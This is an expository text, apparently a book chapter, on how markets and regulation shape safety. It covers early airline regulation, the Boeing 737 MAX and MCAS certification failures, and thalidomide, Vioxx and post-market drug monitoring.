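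Among the smaller of 120 Canadian airlines, however, those with higher margins tended to have more accidents, although those that spent more on maintenance had fewer. One possible reason is that cutting maintenance raises that year's profit, which would make the margin a poor measure of financial health in studies of safety.

Large airlines may have behaved better because the public knew more about them, because they could borrow in bad years, or because the FAA watched them more closely. The record of small commuter airlines suggests that both regulation and reputation improve safety. The FAA tightened its rules for these airlines in 1978, and their passenger death rate in 1979–85 was less than half the 1970–78 rate. But commuter airlines that flew as partners of Allegheny, a large airline, were as safe as jet airlines during the 1970s, mostly before the new rules.

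### The Air Commerce Act of 1926

In the early 1920s the United States had no federal rules for civil aircraft or pilots. Companies hoping to build a transport business shared a reputation with barnstormers, pilots who toured the country performing stunts and selling rides. The *Aircraft Year Book*, an industry annual, attributed 66% of fatal accidents in 1924 to barnstormers.

The FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* recounts that people with commercial interests in air transport pushed the government to set safety standards because they believed aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal action. President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board to study the question, and the board favored federal safety rules. Opponents distrusted government interference or wanted the states to regulate. Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. According to the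 FAA, the act made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying that aircraft were airworthy, investigating accidents, and setting up airways with navigation aids.

An industry's request for its own regulation is a third possibility, beside firms selling safety and governments imposing rules on them. A careful airline could not use advertising to remove the fear that a reckless pilot created, and it had no power to stop him. Requiring everyone to have a licence could reduce the fear and stop the pilot. The same reasoning explains why United and American preferred to drop their argument about mountains. Car makers also disliked talk of danger, but they did not ask Congress for safety standards. People who were afraid of flying could take the train, while few Americans in the 1950s were going to give up driving.

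Several official histories repeat the statement about commercial potential in almost the same words, so they are probably not independent evidence for this account. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, gives much of the credit to Coolidge's political skill. Besides safety rules, the companies wanted the airways and navigation aids that the Act promised, which they would otherwise have had to provide themselves.

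The industry asked for regulation but later objected to some rules, including those on ETOPS and fan-blade inspections. Firms gain from rules that reassure customers or restrain careless rivals, but they have less reason to want rules that add costs passengers will never notice.

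## The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines know aircraft well, but they do not always press for safety. Those buying the Boeing 737 MAX wanted low fuel bills and little retraining for pilots. In trying to give them both, Boeing played down flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. They blame both Boeing and the FAA in strong terms, but rely heavily on internal emails, test records and interviews.

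### What the airlines wanted

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that customers saw little sense in putting new engines on an old design. He expected Boeing to develop a new small aircraft instead.

That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By August Boeing had launched the MAX, a 737 with new engines, and five airlines had committed to 496 of them. An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

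Airlines also wanted pilots of the previous model, the 737 NG, to move to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive and takes pilots off their normal flights. In December 2011 Southwest Airlines, the first US customer, signed a contract under which Boeing would cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest used all its options.

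The chief project engineer told investigators that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 Boeing's managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator, partly because it might have made simulator training necessary. In 2014, before the FAA had decided the question, Boeing announced that current 737 pilots would not need a simulator course. The FAA provisionally agreed in 2016 and estimated that a computer-based course would take about two hours.

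Some foreign airlines asked about simulator sessions in 2017. Boeing's chief technical pilot opposed the idea and talked at least one airline out of it. He later boasted to a colleague about how much money he had saved the company.

Plaintiffs in a Texas class action make a more serious allegation against Southwest. According to the American law firm Beasley Allen, they claim that a Southwest executive urged Boeing in 2016 to install a new MAX alert on one of the airline's older 737s. They say this would have let Boeing tell the FAA that the alert was not new, then switch it off once the MAX was certified.

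### How MCAS worked

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines farther forward and higher on the wings. This made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked as follows:

1. A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wings lose lift. The MAX had a sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one of them.
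2. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots did not have to do anything to start it.
3. If the pilots raised the nose and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could push the nose down again.
4. Pilots could stop this by using two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer, but they first had to work out what was wrong.

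In March 2016 Boeing's managers gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with a malfunction, and FAA guidance assumes they can respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". At least six internal documents recorded this finding between 2015 and 2018. The investigators found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, airlines or pilots, and no rule required it to.

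Boeing staff asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 whether repeated activation was a safety problem. Boeing did not fix the design in response to either question. The chief project engineer, who had approved the 2016 redesign, told investigators he had not known about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the ten-second test.

### The alert that did not work

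The MAX had an alert called "AOA Disagree" to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Boeing had made it a standard feature, but the software linked it to an optional cockpit display of the angle of attack. If an airline had not bought the display, the alert did not work. This affected more than 80% of the MAX fleet.

Boeing blamed its software supplier for the faulty alert, although Boeing had tested and approved that version of the software in July 2015. Boeing noticed the fault in August 2017 and planned to wait until 2020 to correct it. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault before the first crash. The manual it gave Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked.

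The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, so it is uncertain whether a working one would have saved either flight. Even an airline's engineers would have struggled to discover the fault, because a working alert is also normally silent. Whether the alert worked was therefore close to a credence quality, like the strength of a 1956 seat belt.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to switch off power to the stabilizer. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had switched off the power.

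The next day the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

Within days Boeing and the FAA sent pilots advice that did not mention MCAS by name. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software.

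A simple calculation suggests why that might have seemed acceptable. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 30 years would mean one every two years, or about a 19% chance of at least one in any five months. The estimate for the first few months would have been lower because the fleet was still small. Even so, this was a large risk to accept for a known defect, and the estimate itself may have been too low.

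On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The aircraft crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The MAX was still out of service when the committee published its findings 18 months later.

Some critics blamed the airlines and pilots. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and investigators rejected photographs that its mechanic had offered as proof of the sensor repair. But both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. Pilots did recover from the failure on the 28 October flight, but they needed a third pilot to identify it.

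### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check, on its behalf, that parts of a new aircraft's design comply with its rules. These employees know the aircraft well, but they depend on the manufacturer for their jobs.

In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted as the FAA's representatives, 39% of those who answered reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2013, Boeing staff feared that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system. One of the FAA's representatives agreed. Four representatives knew about the ten-second test, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

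The House committee's staff acknowledged that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor, and the agency's certification offices communicated poorly. The agency also let Boeing leave out a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings, accepting its argument that installing one would be impractical and expensive.

After the Lion Air crash, an FAA draft review found that Boeing had complied with the regulations. Boeing and the FAA have both cited this finding in their defense, but the committee concluded that the regulations were inadequate. The committee's conclusion is more persuasive, since a law against selling unapproved aircraft did not prevent this failure. How well prior approval works depends on the information the regulator receives and its willingness to question it.

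### What the crashes cost Boeing

In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. The credit-rating agency Moody's had estimated that Boeing earned $12–15 million on each MAX it delivered, so this was roughly its profit on 1,270 to 1,580 aircraft.

The airlines lost money too. Southwest was reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded aircraft, so 15 days on the ground cost it more than the $1 million discount per aircraft it would have received if simulator training had been required. Boeing gave Southwest $428 million in initial compensation, according to HeraldNet's *Southwest Airlines orders 100 Boeing 737 Max planes*. That was more than the discounts could have cost Boeing, even if Southwest had used all its options.

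Investors reacted little to the first crash. Boeing's share price rose from $383 three weeks before that crash to $440 shortly before the second, then fell to $355 by December 2019. These prices are not adjusted for movements in the wider market, but they do not indicate that the first crash alone put much financial pressure on Boeing.

Airlines cancelled hundreds of MAX orders in 2020. The pandemic had also stopped most people from flying, so it is hard to say how many sales Boeing lost because of the crashes. Southwest ordered 100 more in 2021. It had considered a smaller Airbus, but IndustryWeek's *Boeing Seals Large 737 MAX Order as Airlines Eye Recovery* explains that a second type of aircraft would have raised its maintenance and training costs. Southwest had resisted simulator training to keep such costs down, and the same concern made it reluctant to leave Boeing.

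Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air are suing Boeing, alleging that it overstated the aircraft's safety, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*.

It is hard to tell how many travellers would have avoided the MAX. After the Sioux City crash, researchers could compare bookings because the DC-10 kept flying. Nobody could book a MAX during the long grounding, and the pandemic then distorted demand for all flights.

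### The prosecution, the 2020 law and the door plug

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and improved its compliance over three years. The settlement included $500 million for victims' families.

Congress had changed the certification system a few weeks earlier. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 required manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. It also gave the FAA a say in which company employees could act on the agency's behalf, and introduced penalties for supervisors who interfered with them.

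On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement with prosecutors was due to expire, a door plug, which is a panel that fills an unused exit in the cabin wall, came off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Accident investigators found that the bolts that should have held it in place were missing. This was a manufacturing fault, unrelated to MCAS. Boeing had already received warnings about its factories. In 2018 a senior supervisor at the MAX plant told the 737 programme's general manager that schedule pressure was harming quality, and that the military would have paused production. He testified that the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

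In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors dropped the demand for a guilty plea. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the terms of the new deal:

| Payment or commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
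| Fund for victims' families | $444.5 million |
| Fine | $243.6 million |
| Spending on compliance, safety and quality | $455 million |

Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Judge O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, saying he disagreed that the deal served the public interest but had no power to block it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Some families fought the deal, while Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 others supported it.

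Civil lawsuits continue, and in August 2026 Boeing faced a third federal jury trial in Illinois over damages for the Ethiopian crash (Wood, 2026, *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*). In September 2025 the FAA proposed a fine of $3.1 million, less than Boeing's estimated profit on one MAX, for violations that included interfering with safety officials' independence.

### Why the threat of a huge loss did not work

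Boeing spent $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks between 2013 and 2019, so it could afford a $19 billion loss and had a strong reason to avoid one. Shavell's explanation for careless firms, that they cannot pay for the harm they might cause, therefore does not fit Boeing.

Boeing responded more strongly to the much smaller cost of simulator training than to the risk of a crash. Paying Southwest between $200 million and $391 million would have been worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of a $19 billion loss by at least about 1 to 2 percentage points. Other airlines might have wanted discounts too, which would raise that threshold. There is no evidence that Boeing's managers made this calculation, and the engineer who approved the redesign did not know the facts needed to make it. The cost of training was written into a contract, while the risk of a crash depended on assumptions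 about sensors and pilots that Boeing had not properly tested.

The same airlines had helped make engines more reliable, because ETOPS rules let them fly profitable routes if engine shutdowns were rare. With the MAX, they stood to save money if the FAA required less training, and they did not know what Boeing was leaving out to keep that requirement low.

Boeing began to change the software after the first crash, but in January 2019 it still argued that pilots needed only printed material about MCAS. After the second crash, it redesigned MCAS so that it used both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly. Boeing recommended simulator training in January 2020, almost ten months after the FAA grounded the aircraft.

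## Thalidomide, Vioxx and the monitoring of medicines

Chemie Grünenthal, a German drug company, marketed its sedative thalidomide as safe, but the drug caused severe malformations in thousands of babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. Forty years later, the American company Merck marketed the painkiller Vioxx as gentler on the stomach, and it turned out to cause heart attacks. Both drugs were safer in the way their makers advertised, but they did serious harm of a different kind.

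### A sedative that was hard to overdose on

In the 1950s many people took barbiturates to sleep, and an overdose could kill them. Grünenthal's scientists compared thalidomide with rival sedatives in mice and published the results in 1956. Ruthenberg (2016), in *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy*, reproduces their figures, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight:

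| Drug | Smallest sedative dose | Dose that killed half the animals | Lethal dose ÷ sedative dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 100 | more than 5,000 | more than 50 |
| Sodium bromide | 500 | 8,000 | 16 |
| Valamin | 50 | 725 | 14.5 |
| Doriden | 75 | 600 | 8 |
| Luminal (a barbiturate) | 40 | 300 | 7.5 |
| Methylpentynol | 150 | 750 | 5 |

The test for sleep was crude. Researchers hung a cage of eight mice on a spring, and each movement dipped a wire into acid and produced hydrogen. They counted the mice as asleep when the hydrogen fell to half its usual volume.

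The lethal-dose result was misleading too. Thalidomide dissolves poorly in water, so little of it reached the animals' blood. *The History of Thalidomide* notes that Grünenthal's team never measured how much did. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, which sold the drug in Britain, raised the possibility of poor absorption in his own report. He later found that finely ground thalidomide in sugar solution was highly toxic to mice. Grünenthal had just started selling a preparation of that kind for children.

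From 1957 West Germans could buy thalidomide without a prescription under the name Contergan. It eventually went on sale in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015). The New York Review of Books quotes a 1958 advertisement by Distillers in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, that claimed "no known toxicity". Other Distillers advertisements there showed a child playing with open medicine bottles, and the company called the drug "outstandingly safe". Time's *Sleeping Pill Nightmare* quotes Grünenthal's recommendation, "Excellent for babies."

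The advertising also covered pregnancy. In 1972 the MP Jack Ashley told the House of Commons that Distillers had said the drug "can be given with complete safety to pregnant women" (Hansard, *Thalidomide children*). In another speech, the wording is "without adverse effect on mother or child" (Hansard, 1972). Grünenthal had a study of nursing mothers, but nobody had given thalidomide to a pregnant animal before it went on sale to women.

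Grünenthal says its testing met the standards of the time, but Vargesson describes this as disputed. At least one research team had already done more, mating rats treated with the sedative meprobamate and examining the newborns, according to a 1954 report. The same test might not have revealed thalidomide's limb defects, because affected rat embryos usually die in the womb, but unusually small litters would have been a warning.

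The advertisements were largely right about overdoses. Time reported that 188 people were known to have attempted suicide with thalidomide and survived. Death by overdose was a visible risk that doctors could compare between sedatives, and they favoured the drug that seemed to remove it. In 1960 Contergan accounted for almost half of Grünenthal's turnover.

That income gave the company a reason to play down other harms. From April 1959 pharmacists and doctors told its representatives about patients with tingling, giddiness and cold hands and feet. When a neurologist asked in October whether the drug could damage nerves, Grünenthal replied that no such effects had come to its notice. In an internal document of April 1960, Mückter, one of the scientists behind the mouse study, argued that "everything must be done to avoid prescription enforcement", since much of the turnover came from over-the-counter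 sales. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage associated with long-term use.

### How doctors traced the birth defects

Thalidomide harms an embryo if the mother takes it between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation, when she may not know she is pregnant. The injury becomes visible months later in the child, and often a different doctor sees it. Some women did not know they had taken thalidomide, because Grünenthal also put it in combination products such as a flu remedy.

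The most recognisable injury was phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are short or missing and the hand or foot grows close to the body. It was so rare that a Munich gynaecologist who saw a case in 1959 could find no other in the German literature or in the records of a Bavarian institution going back to 1913. A clinic in Krefeld saw four babies with limb deformities from 1950 to 1959, then 13 in ten months.

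In August 1961 a paediatrician named Weicker had detailed records of 20 cases, and five of them mentioned Contergan. He dismissed the drug as the cause because he believed, wrongly, that Americans used it widely without any such epidemic. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, reconsidered it in November after visiting two more families in which the mother had taken Contergan. Weicker then rechecked his files and found 34 mothers who had used it. Lenz telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November. The company withdrew the drug on 27 November, the day after a newspaper published his suspicion.

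In Sydney the obstetrician William McBride had reached the same conclusion months earlier. Between 4 May and 8 June 1961 he saw three babies with similar malformations at a hospital that delivered 4,000 babies a year, and thalidomide was the only drug in all three mothers' notes. The hospital stopped using it on 13 June. McBride told Distillers' Australian representatives, but the London office did not receive his report until 21 November. He wrote in *The Lancet* that December that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy had multiple severe abnormalities, whereas about 1.5% of all babies have some congenital abnormality.

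If the risk was anywhere near 20%, birth defects were common among the babies of women who took thalidomide at the wrong time in pregnancy. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, 14 exposed pregnancies would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected baby. McBride's figure came from a small number of births, but even a 5% risk would need only 59 pregnancies. A modest study of women in early pregnancy, or careful records of those already taking the drug, would probably have revealed the harm. It stayed hidden because the injuries appeared long after the dose and the makers did not look for them.

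Estimates of thalidomide's harm vary because nobody counted the miscarriages and many prescriptions went unrecorded. Vargesson puts the number of children with severe birth defects at more than 10,000 and infant mortality among the worst affected at up to 40%. The National Archives' *Thalidomide and society* estimates that more than 24,000 babies were born with disabilities. About 5,000 of the children were West German, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*.

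Compensation came late. In 1968 Distillers settled with the families of 62 British children for about £16,000 each, according to Ashley's figures, while denying negligence. It settled with another 338 in 1973, after a newspaper campaign and calls for a boycott of its gin.

### Frances Kelsey and the American application

The United States already had prior approval for medicines. In 1937 an untested liquid drug called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed over 100 Americans, and in 1938 Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But approval took effect automatically if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days.

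The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the month before. She recalled in an FDA oral history interview that her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be an easy first assignment. She found that many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The FDA's pharmacologist questioned how well patients would absorb the drug, and its chemist found mistakes in the translations from German. When Kelsey's husband, also a pharmacologist, read the claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose, he commented, "No other substance can make that claim," according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

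Kelsey stopped the 60-day clock by telling Merrell that its application was incomplete. Early in 1961 she came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor, describing nerve damage in four patients. Merrell's representative, who had not mentioned the letter in several telephone calls, admitted that he had seen it too. Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves, nine months of exposure might harm a fetus. Merrell had studied only its use in late pregnancy. The company offered to put a warning on the label and kept pressing for approval before Christmas, when sedatives sold best. It also argued that people could not kill themselves with thalidomide. Kelsey thought there was some truth in this, but not enough to outweigh the unknowns about the drug.

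Merrell told the FDA on 30 November 1961 that the Germans were withdrawing thalidomide, and it withdrew its own application the following March. Kelsey said she had been very surprised by the birth defects, because her objections had been theoretical. With a better application, Merrell might have won approval before anyone asked about pregnancy. The case therefore supports requiring approval before sale, but the outcome owed much to one persistent reviewer and a careless applicant.

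The 1938 law also had a gap that allowed Merrell to supply thalidomide for research. The company gave it to more than 1,000 doctors and told some that they need not keep many records. Nearly 20,000 patients received the drug, and the FDA identified 17 cases of birth defects in the country, some from pills obtained abroad. Ruthenberg describes one of Merrell's researchers, a Cincinnati obstetrician whose article on thalidomide in late pregnancy was actually written by Merrell's medical director. The obstetrician delivered more than a dozen malformed or stillborn babies. If he had run a genuine trial, he might have discovered the danger before Lenz and McBride.

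### What the 1962 amendments changed

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of high prices. Congress dropped his price controls, but after the thalidomide disaster it passed the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments on 10 October 1962. A set of posters that the FDA made for the law's fiftieth anniversary lists the changes:

| | 1938 law | 1962 amendments |
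|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed before sale | Safety | Safety and effectiveness, from well-controlled clinical studies |
| If the FDA does not act in time | Automatic approval after 60 days | No approval without a positive decision |
| People in drug trials | No consent rule | Informed consent, with some exceptions |
| Harm discovered after sale | No duty to report | Makers must keep records and report promptly |

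The requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which did help people sleep. The rules on consent and reporting were more relevant, since Merrell had distributed the drug widely without telling the FDA and had not volunteered what it knew about nerve damage.

Britain had no system for approving medicines when thalidomide went on sale. In 1958 an official committee exempted the drug from purchase tax by classifying it as a "new drug of proved value", although the committee had not tested it. In 1963 the government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs to examine new medicines.

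### What a drug trial can detect

Even a careful trial will miss rare reactions. An international guideline adopted in 1994 by regulators and drug companies, known as ICH E1, covers medicines that people take for long periods for conditions that do not threaten their lives. It asks for about 1,500 people in total before approval, with 300 to 600 of them treated for six months and at least 100 for a year. For a reaction that affects 1 person in 10,000, the rule of three gives:

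| People treated | Chance of seeing the reaction at least once | Risk ruled out if nobody has it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | above about 1 in 33 |
| 600 | 6% | above about 1 in 200 |
| 1,500 | 14% | above about 1 in 500 |
| 30,000 | 95% | above about 1 in 10,000 |

A company that followed the guideline exactly would therefore have about an 86% chance of seeing no cases. If five million people then took the drug, about 500 of them would have the reaction. Even a single case in the trial might not help much, because the researchers could easily attribute it to something else.

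Requiring 30,000 people in every trial would raise costs and delay useful drugs, so regulators accept smaller trials and rely on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects after they go on sale. In 1964 Britain started the Yellow Card scheme, in which doctors send the authorities a card when they suspect a medicine has harmed a patient. Patients can now report too. The World Health Organization began pooling national reports in 1968 with ten countries. Its programme now has more than 150 members, and a centre in Uppsala, Sweden, runs the database.

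A report becomes a signal, meaning a suspected link that deserves investigation, in several steps:

1. A doctor, patient or company reports a suspected reaction. Nobody has to prove that the drug caused it.
2. Staff record the drug and the reaction in standard terms, so that a computer can count similar reports.
3. The computer checks whether the reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug.
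4. Specialists read the individual cases. They look for other causes and check whether patients recovered after stopping the drug.
5. If the suspicion survives, the regulator may ask for a study, change the warnings or restrict the drug.

A common measure for the third step is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose that regulators have 200 reports about a new drug and 10 of them mention liver failure, while 500 of the 100,000 reports about other drugs do. The ratio is:

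(10 / 200) / (500 / 100,000) = 5% / 0.5% = 10

Evans, Waller and Davis described the method in 2001 and suggested a closer look when there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2 and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation. The ratio does not measure how risky the drug is, because the reports do not show how many people took it or how many reactions went unreported.

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. In general practice the median was lower for serious reactions, at 80%. If 6% of cases are reported, a reaction that affects 1 person in 10,000 will lead to about three reports for every 500,000 people treated. Those 500,000 people are more than 300 times the number in a standard set of trials.

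### Vioxx and the heart

The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two similar enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and swelling, but COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so long-term users can develop bleeding ulcers. Vioxx blocked mainly COX-2.

Ulcers were frequent enough for doctors to know them well, and a painkiller that caused fewer would sell. Merck therefore paid for a large trial called VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000:

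| Outcome | Vioxx | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| Serious stomach and gut problems, per 100 patients a year | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| The most severe of these, such as major bleeding, per 100 patients a year | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Patients who had a heart attack | 0.4% | 0.1% |

In a trial comparing Vioxx with the painkiller naproxen, Vioxx halved the gastrointestinal harm it was designed to reduce, but patients taking it had about four times as many heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. In 2005 the journal's editors reported that the article had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, which had 20 rather than 17, compared with four in the naproxen group.

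In September 2001 the FDA warned Merck that its promotion of Vioxx played down the heart findings, and in 2002 the company added them to the label. Merck kept selling the drug until results came from a trial that compared it directly with a placebo to see whether it prevented growths in the colon. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year on Vioxx, compared with 0.78 on the placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it.

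In a 2005 paper in *The Lancet*, FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues studied 1.4 million painkiller users in a Californian health plan. They found that the odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher with Vioxx than with Celebrex, a similar drug, and found no sign that naproxen, another painkiller, protected the heart. They estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease across the United States. That total assumes the risks they measured also applied to people elsewhere, and patients who received Vioxx may have differed from the others in ways the records did not show. But two randomized trials also found a higher heart risk with Vioxx.

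Spontaneous reports had little chance of exposing the cardiovascular harm from Vioxx, because few doctors would suspect a painkiller when a 65-year-old with arthritis had a heart attack. Thalidomide's harm was easier to notice because phocomelia was so unusual that three cases alarmed McBride. A doctor with 100 patients on Vioxx for a year would have expected 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among them, compared with about 0.8 without the drug.

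Vioxx fits the claim that firms fund safety work on harms that buyers compare. It fits less well with the claim that regulation takes care of the rest. The regulator had approved the drug, and it knew about the evidence of harm from Merck's own trial for years before the withdrawal. In 2007, after the withdrawal, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits, about two years of the drug's sales at their peak.

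### The 2007 law and the Sentinel system

Before 2007 the FDA could negotiate with a company over new warnings or studies but had little power to require them once a drug was on sale. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 let the agency order safety studies and label changes and restrict how companies distribute risky drugs. Congress also told the FDA to build a monitoring system with access to the records of 100 million people by 2012.

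The resulting system, Sentinel, lets the FDA look for harm without waiting for reports. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but arrange them in a common format. The FDA sends them a program that counts, for example, heart attacks among new users of two competing drugs. Each organisation runs it on its own computers and returns only the totals. These totals include people who took the drug and stayed well, whom Yellow Card reports do not count.

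The blood thinner dabigatran was an early test of Sentinel. After the drug went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. A Sentinel pilot found that new users bled no more often than new users of warfarin, an older drug whose bleeding was so familiar that doctors probably seldom reported it. A more thorough FDA study of older patients in 2014 found more bleeding in the stomach and gut with dabigatran than with warfarin, but fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain. Quick comparisons can mislead because insurance records often lack details such as smoking or aspirin bought without a prescription.

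Large databases work best once somebody knows what to look for. Semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, first went on sale in the United States in 2018. In 2023 eye specialists in Boston noticed an odd cluster, much as McBride had. Within a week they saw three patients who had lost vision because of poor blood flow to the optic nerve, and all three were taking semaglutide. The specialists published a study in 2024, and other researchers checked the link in much larger sets of records. In June 2025 the European Medicines Agency concluded that the condition may affect up to 1 in 10,000 people taking the drug, a risk that trials of standard size tend to miss.

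Regulators are still trying to shorten the time between a report and a warning. In June 2025 Britain's medicines regulator asked people admitted to hospital with pancreatitis while taking semaglutide or similar drugs to submit a Yellow Card report, and invited them to join a study of whether their genes had raised their risk. In August 2025 the FDA began publishing reports of suspected reactions daily instead of every three months. Faster publication helps outside researchers, but the data still omit cases that nobody reports.

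### What approval rules cost

Approval rules can also lead to deaths by delaying useful drugs, a criticism that matters to anyone proposing an "FDA for AI". The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known early case in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). About 40 new drugs a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman estimated from the growth of the drug market that the earlier rate would have continued without the new rules. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their medicines. He also argued that the rules had little to improve, because doctors and patients had already been punishing sellers of ineffective drugs well enough.

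The FDA's review of older drugs is evidence against that last point. The agency eventually found that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. Some of the drugs that disappeared after 1962 were therefore no loss. Peltzman could reply that the one-third figure counts drugs, not prescriptions, and that the ineffective drugs may have sold badly. But the drugs in the review had stayed on sale for years, so doctors and patients had not driven them off the market.

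Other critics of Peltzman questioned how much of the decline the law had caused. The number of new drugs had started to fall a few years before 1962. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would otherwise have matched Britain's, American rules explain only part of it. But Britain had introduced its own, milder controls in the meantime, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation.

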